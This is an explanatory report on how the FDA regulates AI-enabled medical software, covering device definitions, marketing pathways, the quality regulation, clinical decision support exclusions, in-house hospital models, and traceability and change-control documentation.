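# FDA expectations for auditability and change control of AI-enabled medical software

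## The FDA's rules for medical software and the terms they use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold in the United States and inspects the firms that make them. Software can legally be a medical device, just as hardware can. One example is a program that searches brain scans for bleeding. Congress has not written a separate device law for artificial intelligence (AI). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), AI products are subject to the same risk classes, submission requirements and quality rules as any other device.

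### What counts as a device

The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a device as any instrument, machine, implant or similar article, including its components and accessories, that is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. The definition excludes articles that work mainly through chemical action in the body, as most drugs do. Congress has also excluded several kinds of software, such as programs for hospital administration.

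Intended use matters more than technology in deciding whether software meets the definition of a medical device. Code that tracks a pulse for general fitness may not meet the definition, while nearly identical code sold to detect a dangerous heart rhythm does. A software function that meets the definition is called a device software function. It can stand alone, as an app or cloud service does, or run inside hardware such as an infusion pump. An AI-enabled device has at least one device software function that implements an AI model. The FDA defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people. Machine learning is a subset of AI in which an algorithm improves at a task by training on data.

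The duties fall on the manufacturer. The *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a manufacturer as anyone who designs, makes, assembles or processes a finished device, including a firm that only develops its specifications. This definition applies whether a person or a software tool wrote the source code.

### Risk classes and routes to market

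The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk: low (class I), moderate (class II) and high (class III). Manufacturers in all three classes have basic duties called general controls, including registering the business, reporting adverse events and running a quality system. The class also largely determines what a manufacturer has to show before selling the device. Most AI-enabled devices so far have been class II.

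A marketing submission, the request for permission to sell, takes one of three forms:

- A 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is the usual form for moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must share an intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
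- A De Novo request suits a device of low or moderate risk that is new enough to have no predicate. Once the FDA grants it, the device can serve as the predicate for later 510(k)s, so one De Novo can open the way for a whole product type.
- Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for class III. The manufacturer cannot lean on a comparison and has to supply evidence, usually clinical, that the device itself is safe and effective.

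The 510(k) is also the quickest pathway. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, gives the FDA's usual time for a 510(k) decision as 90 days and its goal for a De Novo decision as 150. Both periods include only days of FDA review. The median AI-enabled device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance.

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized since 1995. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 of them in September 2026, up from the roughly 1,450 in the Congressional Research Service's June briefing. The newer count comes from the list's September 4 update, which covers decisions only through June 29. The FDA authorized 1,553 of the devices (about 96%) through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. Radiology accounts for 1,230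 and cardiovascular medicine, the next largest category, for 154. The FDA authorized 42 of these devices in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone.

"FDA-approved" is a loose description of that total. The FDA uses "approved" for PMA devices, "cleared" for 510(k) devices, and "granted" for De Novo requests; "authorized" covers all three. The total is best read as a minimum, because the FDA compiles the list from product codes and published summaries and can miss a device whose summary never mentions AI. The agency explains on the page for its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* that a device without a published summary is left out until a later update. Older devices are also added late. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, found 331 authorizations for 2025 in the March 2026 version of the list; the September version has 335 for that year.

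### Which documents bind

Much of what manufacturers call "FDA requirements" is advice. The documents rank as follows, from most to least binding.

1. Statutes. Congress enacts them, and they prevail over everything below. The main one here is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Lawyers cite it by two sets of numbers, which can confuse a newcomer: section 201(h) of the Act and 21 U.S.C. 321(h) are the same definition of a device.
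2. Regulations. The FDA issues these under powers that Congress gave it, and they have the force of law. They appear in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, hence "21 CFR Part 820".
3. Recognized standards. Outside bodies write these technical documents and the FDA accepts them for use in submissions. Following one is normally voluntary, though a manufacturer that declares conformity has to mean it.
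4. Final guidance. Here the FDA sets out its current thinking on how to satisfy the law. It binds neither the public nor the agency, and a manufacturer may take another path that meets the statutes and regulations.
5. Draft guidance. The FDA publishes a draft to collect comments, and the final version may differ.
6. Discussion papers. These float ideas and ask questions before the agency has settled on a policy. A recent example is the paper on generative AI devices that the FDA (2026) issued on August 18.

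The predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI model in advance, has passed through most of these ranks. The FDA proposed it in a discussion paper in April 2019, and Congress wrote it into the Act in December 2022. The FDA then published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. PCCPs had no legal basis in 2019 and have had a statutory one since 2022, but most of the detail about what a good plan contains is still a recommendation.

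In an FDA regulation, "must" (or the older "shall") creates a duty, while "should" in guidance means that the agency suggests or recommends something but does not require it, as the FDA explains in its standard preamble. When the FDA uses "must" in guidance, it is usually restating a statute or regulation, and that law is what makes the requirement binding. Ignoring guidance is still risky, because it describes the thinking of the agency whose staff will review the submission. A manufacturer that departs from it should expect to explain how its own method satisfies the law.

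### The quality regulation and the penalties behind it

The most important binding rule for records and changes is the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR), 21 CFR Part 820, which replaced the Quality System Regulation on February 2, 2026. The QMSR incorporates by reference a particular edition of an international standard for device makers' quality systems, ISO 13485:2016. This makes the standard's requirements part of federal law, and manufacturers must document a quality system that complies with those that apply to them. The FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the rule that created the QMSR, also added provisions to keep the standard consistent with the agency's other requirements. Where a clause of the standard conflicts with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Act controls. Most class I devices are exempt from the standard's design and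 development requirements, but those automated with software are not.

If a manufacturer breaks these rules, its device may be "adulterated" or "misbranded". The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* bars anyone from putting either kind into interstate commerce.

For food and drugs, "adulterated" often means contaminated, but Congress gave the word a much wider meaning for devices. Under the U.S. Code, a device is adulterated if the methods or controls used to make it don't meet the quality-system requirements. Failing to keep a required design record could be enough, even if every unit works perfectly. Other grounds include selling a class III device without the approval it needs, falsely declaring that a device conforms to a recognized standard, and delaying or refusing an inspection.

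"Misbranded" mostly concerns what the manufacturer tells people about a device. One ground, in the U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices*, is labeling that is "false or misleading in any particular". Labeling includes the sticker on the box and all the written and graphic material that accompanies the device. Omissions can also make labeling misleading. For example, a manual that states a model's overall accuracy but leaves out a known weakness in children could mislead even if every sentence in it were true.

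### Auditability, traceability and change control

People often use these three words interchangeably. An imaginary hospital monitor uses an AI model to score each patient's risk of sudden deterioration from 0 to 100, and sounds an alarm at 80. Several hospitals complain that the alarm comes too late, so the manufacturer lowers the threshold to 70.

Traceability means that a reader can follow recorded links from the requirement that staff get enough warning, and from the risk that a late alarm delays treatment, to the setting in the code, the patient data behind the choice of 70 and the tests of the new value. The links also work in reverse, so an engineer who sees the number 70 in the code can find out why it is there.

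Change control is the procedure a manufacturer follows before releasing a change. Someone describes the proposed change and assesses its other possible effects. For example, a lower threshold will probably produce more false alarms, and nurses who hear too many may stop responding. The team then tests the new version. Verification shows that the software meets its specification, so that the alarm sounds at 70 and stays silent at 69. Validation shows that the monitor meets its users' needs, which here means that nurses on a working ward get warnings early enough to act on. An authorized person approves the change, and the file records each step. Before release, the manufacturer also has to decide whether the change needs a new marketing submission.

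A product is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct what happened from its records, without depending on what the engineers remember. For example, an investigator in November should be able to establish which threshold a monitor was using on the night a patient died in March, who had set it, and on what evidence. This is much easier with an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted each electronic record, and when.

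A firm can have change control without traceability, as when a signed change request leaves out the risk of a late alarm. It can also have traceability for only the current version. If engineers overwrite the table of links at every release, the firm can't use it to find out what the threshold was in March.

Part 820 does not use the word "auditability". It uses "traceability" to mean following physical devices through production and distribution, so a manufacturer can comply with the traceability clause without linking its requirements to its code.

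### Locked, retrained and adaptive models

In the monitor example, a person chose the new threshold. With machine learning, the software's behavior can also change because the model has learned from new data, and how well change control can work depends on how the model learns.

A locked model's parameters, the internal numbers that training sets, stay fixed after release, so the same scan always gives the same result. A periodically retrained model is a series of locked models. The manufacturer trains it again on newer data, perhaps every few months, and releases the result as a new version. Each version stays fixed long enough for someone to test it, approve it and keep a copy. A model that adapts in use is harder to manage because it changes its parameters as it processes patients' data. These changes happen without a new release to approve, and copies in two hospitals may come to give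 different results for the same patient. To reconstruct a past decision, the manufacturer would need a record of the model's state at that time.

Mesko describes AI devices in general as able to evolve and learn over time, which is true of the technology but not of a locked product. A locked model can still become less accurate, even though the software does not change, if its inputs no longer resemble the training data. This is called drift, and it can happen when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat an older population.

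The FDA's system fits locked models best. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. If a change needs further review, the manufacturer generally files a new 510(k) or, for a device with premarket approval, a PMA supplement. A firm that retrains its model four times a year must decide each time whether the update needs a new submission, unless an authorized PCCP already covers it.

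## When clinical workflow and decision-support software counts as a device

The FDA's rules on records and changes apply to a firm's software only if it is a device, and much hospital software isn't. Congress set most of the current boundary in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section excludes five kinds of software function from the definition of a device.

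### The five exclusions

- Administrative support of a health care facility. Shapiro and Newberger (2017), in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone*, quote the statutory list, which includes financial records, claims or billing information, appointment schedules and business analytics.
- Encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as long as the function has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease.
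- Electronic patient records that do the work of a paper chart. Health professionals, or people they supervise, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must also belong to a system certified under the federal health IT program, and the function must not interpret them for diagnosis or treatment.
- Transferring, storing, converting or displaying laboratory results and other device data, again without interpreting them.
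- Clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide about a patient's care, if it meets four criteria.

According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law journal article, some of these categories were arguably never under FDA control, and Congress wanted to end the confusion. The FDA later amended its regulations to match the law. Emergo by UL (2021), a consultancy, lists eight device classifications from which the agency removed the excluded functions, including the one for medical image storage.

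Congress lets the FDA regulate an excluded record-keeping, data-transfer or decision-support function as a device if the agency finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA must first give notice, take comments and issue a final order. The Cures Act also requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software. This requirement appears in the notes to the U.S. Code.

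### The four decision-support criteria

Decision support causes most of the disputes because a function must meet all four criteria to fall outside the device definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final, nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets each one.

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test system, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as electrocardiogram (ECG) leads. A "pattern" means repeated measurements. One glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.
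2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, while the scan behind it does not.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients or their caregivers fails. In the FDA's view, so does software that replaces or directs the professional's judgment.
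4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA first issued final guidance on these criteria in 2022 and interpreted them strictly. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) describes an exemption that is much narrower than in the 2019 draft and excludes software that supports time-critical decisions. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected text on January 29.

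The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA held that a specific diagnosis, a treatment directive or a risk score for a particular disease went beyond a "recommendation". It still reads the statute that way for specific outputs and directives. But when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. Its examples include a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

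Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than exclusion from the device definition. A function under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy by revising the guidance, without going to Congress. A developer who relies on enforcement discretion would be wise to keep design and test records good enough to support a later submission.

Three smaller changes also favor developers:

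- In 2022 the FDA defined medical information about a patient largely by what clinicians would normally tell each other. That is no longer decisive, provided that well-understood and accepted sources support the information's relevance to care.
- Routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not form a "pattern".
- Urgency now counts mainly against independent review, since a hurried clinician has no time to check the software's reasoning. In 2022 it also counted heavily against treating the output as a recommendation. The January 29 correction deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, though several of the FDA's examples still list urgency under both criteria.

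Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's updates change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in the agency's approach to digital health. Cooley's description is more accurate for software that analyzes images or raises urgent alarms, because those products remain devices. Developers of long-term risk scores benefit considerably more from the updates.

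The FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size. On January 7, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin, but the January 29 version of the text still lists that guidance among the policies that apply.

### Independent review of an opaque model

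Many AI models are opaque, in that even their developers can't follow how millions of internal numbers combine into one output. The FDA does not exclude such models from the decision-support exemption, and it names AI and machine learning techniques among the possible methods behind a recommendation. Nor does it ask for the source code. It recommends that the developer explain, in the software or its labeling:

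- what the product is for, who should use it and on which patients;
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, with a description of the data and the results of clinical studies;
- what is known and unknown about the patient at hand, including missing or unexpected values.

The first three items can be written once for each version. The last has to appear with each recommendation and is the hardest to provide for an opaque model. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that uses information in the medical record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and disclosed its purpose, users and summary performance, and its recommendations don't require urgent action. The FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor can't tell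 which facts the tool took from the record, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

A simpler tool that uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to list follow-up options does not count as a device. The doctor sees the inputs and their dates, a plain explanation of the analysis, a comparison with similar patients and a warning about days with no data.

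A developer of a large neural network could fix most of the mammogram tool's faults by disclosing more, but identifying the key variables is harder. Some programs estimate which inputs mattered most to a model's output, but an estimate can look convincing without matching what the model computed, and the FDA sets no test for whether it matches. The agency says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their presentation works. It also warns against information overload, so a developer could not safely rely on giving the doctor a 200-page validation report.

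This criterion reflects a concern about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. The FDA reasons that it grows under time pressure, so a recommendation for an urgent decision does not meet the criterion even if it is well explained.

### How added features change a product's status

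Billing software that reads finished notes and proposes codes for an insurance claim falls under the administrative support exclusion. The exclusion depends on the software's purpose, so it applies even if the software is built on a large language model. If the vendor adds a message telling the doctor that a patient's laboratory results suggest undiagnosed kidney disease, the message is advice about diagnosis and the exclusion doesn't cover it. To avoid counting as a device function, the message would have to meet the four decision-support criteria, and it might well do so if it showed the results and the guideline applied to them.

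The FDA's guidance has no example of an ambient note-taking tool, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. If the draft only records what the doctor and patient said, and the doctor checks it, the exclusion for patient records fits best. If the draft adds a diagnosis nobody mentioned, the tool is interpreting the encounter, and the decision-support criteria apply. The FDA treats software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis by analyzing the sound of users coughing or reciting sentences. If a note-taking tool had a feature that listened for signs of illness in the patient's voice, that feature would be a device for the same reason, however carefully the doctor reviewed the result.

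The FDA lists software as a device if it detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patient information and alerts a professional. Removing the word "sepsis" is unlikely to change this, because the agency also lists a tool that looks for general deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. A much simpler tool can fall outside the device category, such as one that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin, using a range that the laboratory or doctor has set.

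Whether the FDA enforces device requirements against a risk score can depend on the score's time horizon. The FDA would not enforce them against the cardiovascular tool described above, but it would if the same tool predicted an event within the next 24 hours. It also extends enforcement discretion to estimates of the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It gives no cutoff between one day and 90 days, so a developer whose model predicts an event within a week has to argue from how urgent the decision is.

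Software that searches head scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of a queue is a device because it analyzes medical images, even if a radiologist later reads every scan. A worklist sorted by arrival time, or by the "urgent" label that the ordering doctor chose, analyzes no image and would normally be administrative. Software that uses the radiologist's written findings instead of the scan also analyzes no image, but it may still be a device. For example, the FDA treats software as a device if it uses those findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke center, because that decision is urgent.

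An AI agent that drafts orders for drugs and tests can stay outside active FDA oversight if a doctor decides whether to place them. The agency does not count tools that offer sets of standard orders as devices, provided that the doctor can review the basis for those orders. It also extends enforcement discretion to a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider. These policies no longer fit if the agent places the orders itself, because nobody reviews their basis before treatment begins and the software has replaced the professional's judgment. Adding a button that lets a doctor approve forty drafts at once would probably not change this, since the doctor would have reviewed very little.

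Utah is testing a product near this boundary. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) describes a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic helps renew existing prescriptions. In the initial phase, a licensed practitioner still authorizes every request. In April, the state's medical licensing board nevertheless recommended suspending the program, arguing that a renewal calls for a fresh clinical assessment. State permission to run such a service does not determine whether the software is a device under federal law.

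### Products that mix device and non-device functions

A hospital record system may store charts, send bills and run a sepsis alert. Section 520(o) requires the FDA to treat these functions separately, so the agency cannot regulate billing or chart storage as a device just because the same product includes the alert. When it reviews the alert, however, the FDA may assess how the other functions affect it.

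This matters for change control because an update to a non-device function can make a device function unsafe. For example, if the storage function starts recording temperatures in Fahrenheit after an update while the alert still processes them as Celsius, the alert no longer works safely, even though nobody has changed it. The manufacturer therefore needs to know which non-device functions feed the alert, include their failures in its risk analysis and test the alert when they change. The FDA's separate guidance on multiple-function products takes the same approach. Designing the product so that its functions are well separated reduces this work.

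Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, warned in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (February 2025) that adding an AI function could turn an entire electronic record system into a device subject to premarket review. The statute makes that outcome unlikely because it protects the non-device functions in a mixed product. The worry about cost is more reasonable, since a vendor with one regulated function has to run a quality system for it and keep monitoring everything connected to it.

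Some vendors may leave out useful features to avoid device status. The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* describe developers who remove risk probabilities and time-sensitive alerts from their products for this reason. The incentive is real, though the account calls for some caution because the foundation campaigns for less regulation.

### Records for software outside FDA control

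The FDA does not require makers of software outside the device definition to keep a design file or complaint records, or to file a submission when the software changes. Other bodies provide some oversight. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, found oversight split among several federal agencies and civil rights laws, with no one coordinating them.

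The closest thing to a federal documentation rule for decision support is HTI-1, a 2024 rule from the HHS office that certifies electronic record systems. It requires developers who supply a predictive tool with a certified system to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its purpose, training data, known limits, test results and update schedule. The requirement took effect in January 2025. That December, the office proposed removing these "model card" requirements in a rule called HTI-5. A proposal has no legal effect until the office makes it final, so developers should check the current text of 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11) before dropping their model cards.

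The rule has gaps even as written in 2024. Certification is voluntary, though Medicare's payment programs give hospitals strong reasons to use certified systems. The rule also doesn't cover a model that a hospital builds for itself or buys from a firm with no certified product.

Separately, the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires health care providers, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. These logs can show who opened a chart, but they need not show which version of a model drafted a note in it or what the draft said before the doctor edited it. A hospital that wants to reconstruct an AI tool's part in a decision has to ask for that record in its contract with the vendor.

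State law on AI in health care is growing quickly and unevenly. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills in the first half of 2026, and governors had signed 33 into law across 22 states by the end of July, according to Tanner's article. A vendor that sells nationally may have to satisfy the strictest of these laws.

A developer whose software the FDA does not regulate should at least keep a dated note that explains why each function is not a device and lists the function's purpose, users and inputs. The developer should reread the note before every release, because a single engineer could add the kidney-disease message to the billing coder in an afternoon.

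### Models that hospitals build themselves

Large hospitals also write their own models, often to predict which patients will deteriorate or return. The device definition depends on intended use and has no general exception for software that a hospital makes for itself. But the FDA's system is designed around firms that sell products, and hospitals are often unsure how the rules apply to them. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that the agency's nonbinding documents have added to the confusion. The university argues that researchers and AI companies can face closer scrutiny than vendors of medical record systems, even when both groups' models do the same job at similar risk.

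In a 2026 JAMA Health Forum article, former FDA commissioner Gottlieb asked Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use. The centers would not have to treat the models as commercial devices, but the models would still be regulated. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that three experts supported the plan. Three interviews are thin evidence of agreement in the field. Gottlieb also has business interests in medical AI. Healthcare Dive reported in 2025 that Gottlieb was a partner in a venture capital firm and sat on the board of Tempus AI.

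A sound argument for a local regime is that a model's performance depends on where it runs. Researchers interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, want every hospital to validate models on its own patients. They cite a widely used sepsis model from the record-system company Epic as evidence that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results elsewhere. A center that builds a model from its own records already has data from the right patients to test it on.

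The main objection is that hospitals may not be able to do the work. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that Robert Califf, another former FDA commissioner, warned that "no health system in the United States" can currently validate an algorithm once it is in use. The law professor Michelle Mello has similarly said that most hospitals lack the means for rigorous testing, in Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025). *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that monitoring was poorly developed, though some staff were inventing their own methods. One informatics specialist wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with a check for drift every three months.

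UC San Diego's position raises a different objection. The university wants one approach regardless of who builds the tool, and a special regime for academic centers would apply different rules to identical models. A late alert could harm a patient in the same way whoever built the model. Califf, Mello and the university all wrote before Gottlieb's 2026 article, so these are objections to the idea rather than replies to the article.

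In *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026), University of California Health, which runs six academic health centers, asked HHS to start with sandboxes, supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes some rules. In *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), pathologists proposed that laboratories validate their own AI as they already do the tests they develop in-house, with a pathologist responsible. They feared that a new FDA rule on such tests would end the practice, but a federal court struck the rule down in March 2025.

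As *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* explains, a health institution in the European Union can build and use its own medical AI without the usual conformity assessment if it meets safety and quality-management standards. It may not do so on an industrial scale, and it must show that no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs.

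## Tracing requirements, risks, code, data and tests

Once a software function counts as a device, its manufacturer has to keep evidence of how it designed, tested and changed that function. Engineers, quality managers and security staff all call some of this evidence an "audit trail", but they often mean different records. In the case of the hospital monitor whose alarm threshold fell from 80 to 70, the design records explain the choice of 70. The edit history of those records identifies who wrote and approved them. A log on the monitor itself establishes which threshold applied on the night a patient died. A firm can have any of these without the others, and they have different legal sources:

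- Design traceability links each requirement and risk to the design, code, data and tests. The QMSR makes it binding through ISO 13485's clauses on design and development.
- The change history of electronic quality records is binding under both the QMSR and 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's regulation on electronic records. Part 11 uses "audit trail" only in this sense.
- Device logs record what a product did in use and who had access to it. No general FDA regulation requires them, though the agency's conditions for a few device types, such as some automated insulin pumps, do. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes cybersecurity a legal duty for connected devices, and nonbinding guidance recommends logging as part of it.

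### Design records under the quality regulation

ISO 13485's design planning clause (7.3.2) requires manufacturers to connect requirements with the design. Its traceability clause (7.5.9) is about tracking devices. In the FDA training talk *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, Tartal explains that the design plan needs a method for tracing outputs to inputs. Inputs are the requirements, and outputs are whatever the design work produces. For an AI-enabled device, outputs include the source code, the trained model and the threshold applied to its scores.

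Five other clauses determine what the records have to contain:

- Inputs (7.3.3) cover function, performance, usability and safety, and take in the results of the risk analysis. They must be complete, unambiguous and free of conflicts. Tartal's example of a bad input is a weight of three pounds "plus or minus one kilogram". "High accuracy" would be a bad input for an AI model, because nobody could say whether a test result met it.
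- Verification (7.3.6) follows a written plan with methods, acceptance criteria and statistical techniques. A team that tests its model and then picks the pass mark has not followed such a plan.
- Validation (7.3.7) uses representative product, such as early production units, and the firm records why it chose them. It must finish before release to customers. For AI, the safest reading is that the team validates the exact model it will ship, inside the software that will surround it.
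- Changes (7.3.9) need a judgment of their significance, then review, verification or validation as appropriate, and approval, all before the firm implements them. The firm also considers the effect on risk and on products it has already delivered.
- The design and development file (7.3.10) contains or points to all these records for each device type or family.

Many firms still call this last item the design history file, a term the QMSR dropped. Scilife's *Design History File*, a software vendor's guide, distinguishes it from the medical device file required by clause 4.2.3, which collects the current specifications and procedures. An engineer would look in the medical device file for the current threshold, and in the design file for the reason it is no longer 80.

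The FDA expects manufacturers to document design changes made after they approve the initial inputs, and any change that corrects a design deficiency after release to production. It does not expect them to keep records of every change proposed in the very early stages of design. The old regulation required each design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review, but the QMSR does not explicitly require this. Clause 7.3.5 requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, and the manufacturer chooses them. A small AI company could therefore review a model without an independent reviewer, although FDA officials said at a town hall in January 2026 that they expect reviewers to provide meaningful oversight.

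Manufacturers can also choose the format. At the same event, officials described the risk traceability matrix, a table that connects each risk to its controls and tests, as a popular way to document risk. But the FDA does not require a particular tool, a numerical estimate of risk or conformity with ISO 14971, the usual standard for risk management. It does require the firm to document its risk-based decisions and keep them as quality records. Linked tickets could satisfy the regulation just as a matrix could, if a reader can follow the links.

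Tartal says that the design requirements do not apply to feasibility studies or proof of concept, and that a firm should document where research ends and design begins. Engineers can discard a prototype of conventional software and write the product from specifications, but machine-learning teams often carry data from the research stage into the product. If nobody recorded which hospitals supplied the scans or which patients the team excluded, starting a design file later will not recover that information. It is therefore sensible to record the origin of any dataset that might end up in a product, even during research.

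Makers of devices that support or sustain life must also follow the standard's clause 7.5.9.2 if a device's failure could reasonably be expected to cause significant injury. The clause, written for implants, requires records of components that could make the device unsafe. Under the eCFR text of Part 820, components include software and firmware. The rule could apply to an AI monitor because the FDA's definition of a life-sustaining device includes one that provides information essential to keeping a vital bodily function going. Some firms told the FDA that such records would be hard to keep for off-the-shelf technology, but the agency disagreed and kept the rule.

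The case for this documentation rests partly on old evidence. According to Tartal, an FDA study found that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. Congress gave the agency power over design in 1990. The 44% figure is tentative, and the devices of the 1980s had little software, but an FDA review of recalls from 2003 to 2012 still found design and software among the most frequent causes.

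### IEC 62304, the software lifecycle standard

ISO 13485 applies to all kinds of medical device, so it contains little detail on software engineering. *Medical device software* (IEC 62304, 2006) provides that detail. It sets out processes for planning, requirements, architecture, detailed design, coding, integration, testing, maintenance, risk management, configuration management and problem resolution. Its traceability requirements go further than those of ISO 13485. A manufacturer that follows the standard links system requirements to software requirements, tests and risk controls, and links each change request to its approval and to any problem report that prompted it.

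According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Guide*, the current edition of IEC 62304 is 1.1, which is the 2006 text with a 2015 amendment, and this is the edition listed in the FDA's recognition record. A second edition has been in development for years. In July 2026, the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reported that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and was preparing another. The institute expects publication in 2029, while the IEC forecasts October 2028. The new edition would cover health software in general, including fitness apps. Until the FDA recognizes it, a manufacturer should cite Edition 1.1.

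IEC 62304 is voluntary in the United States, and it leaves two large gaps. It does not cover validation or final release of the device, even if the device consists entirely of software, so a firm can follow every clause and still have no evidence that radiologists find more nodules with its product. The standard also has no clause on training data. It was written for programs that people specify and write, so a model that learned its behavior from 40,000 scans is hard to describe as a "software unit" with a detailed design.

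The standard sorts software into safety classes A, B and C according to the harm a failure could cause, with the most work required for class C. When assigning a class, a manufacturer assumes the software will fail but may count protections outside the software, such as a hardware cutoff. The FDA does not count those protections when it decides how much documentation a submission needs, so the standard's classes don't translate directly into the agency's two documentation levels.

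### What the 2023 guidance recommends for a submission

Those levels come from the FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), a final, nonbinding guidance that replaced one from 2005. The 2023 text predates the QMSR and still uses the older terms. The FDA has added a cover note directing readers to the current regulation.

Enhanced documentation is for devices whose software could create a probable risk of death or serious injury if it failed or had a flaw. The manufacturer judges this risk before any controls are in place and has to consider foreseeable misuse and weak cybersecurity. Basic documentation is for all other devices. The FDA generally recommends Enhanced documentation for class III devices, though a manufacturer can argue for Basic.

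In the FDA's examples, a sepsis alarm in critical care and an AI program that screens retinal images both need Enhanced documentation, because a false result could lead to serious injury. A consumer app that detects a possible irregular heart rhythm needs only Basic documentation, since it does not replace ordinary diagnosis. An aid for assessing mild concussion is also Basic. Software that detects lung nodules resembles the retinal example, so its maker should probably plan for Enhanced documentation.

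At both levels the submission includes a description of the software, a risk management file, the software requirements, architecture diagrams, test evidence, a version history and a list of known defects that the firm decided not to fix. The levels differ in three main places:

| Element | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Software design specification | Keep in the design file; the FDA may ask for it | Submit |
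| Tests | Summary of all testing, plus full protocol and report for the complete system | Also full protocols and reports for individual units and their integration |
| Configuration management and maintenance | Summary | Summary and the complete plans |

A firm can submit a declaration of conformity to the relevant parts of IEC 62304 instead of the material in the last row. At the Basic level, a firm submits less but still has to keep the same documentation.

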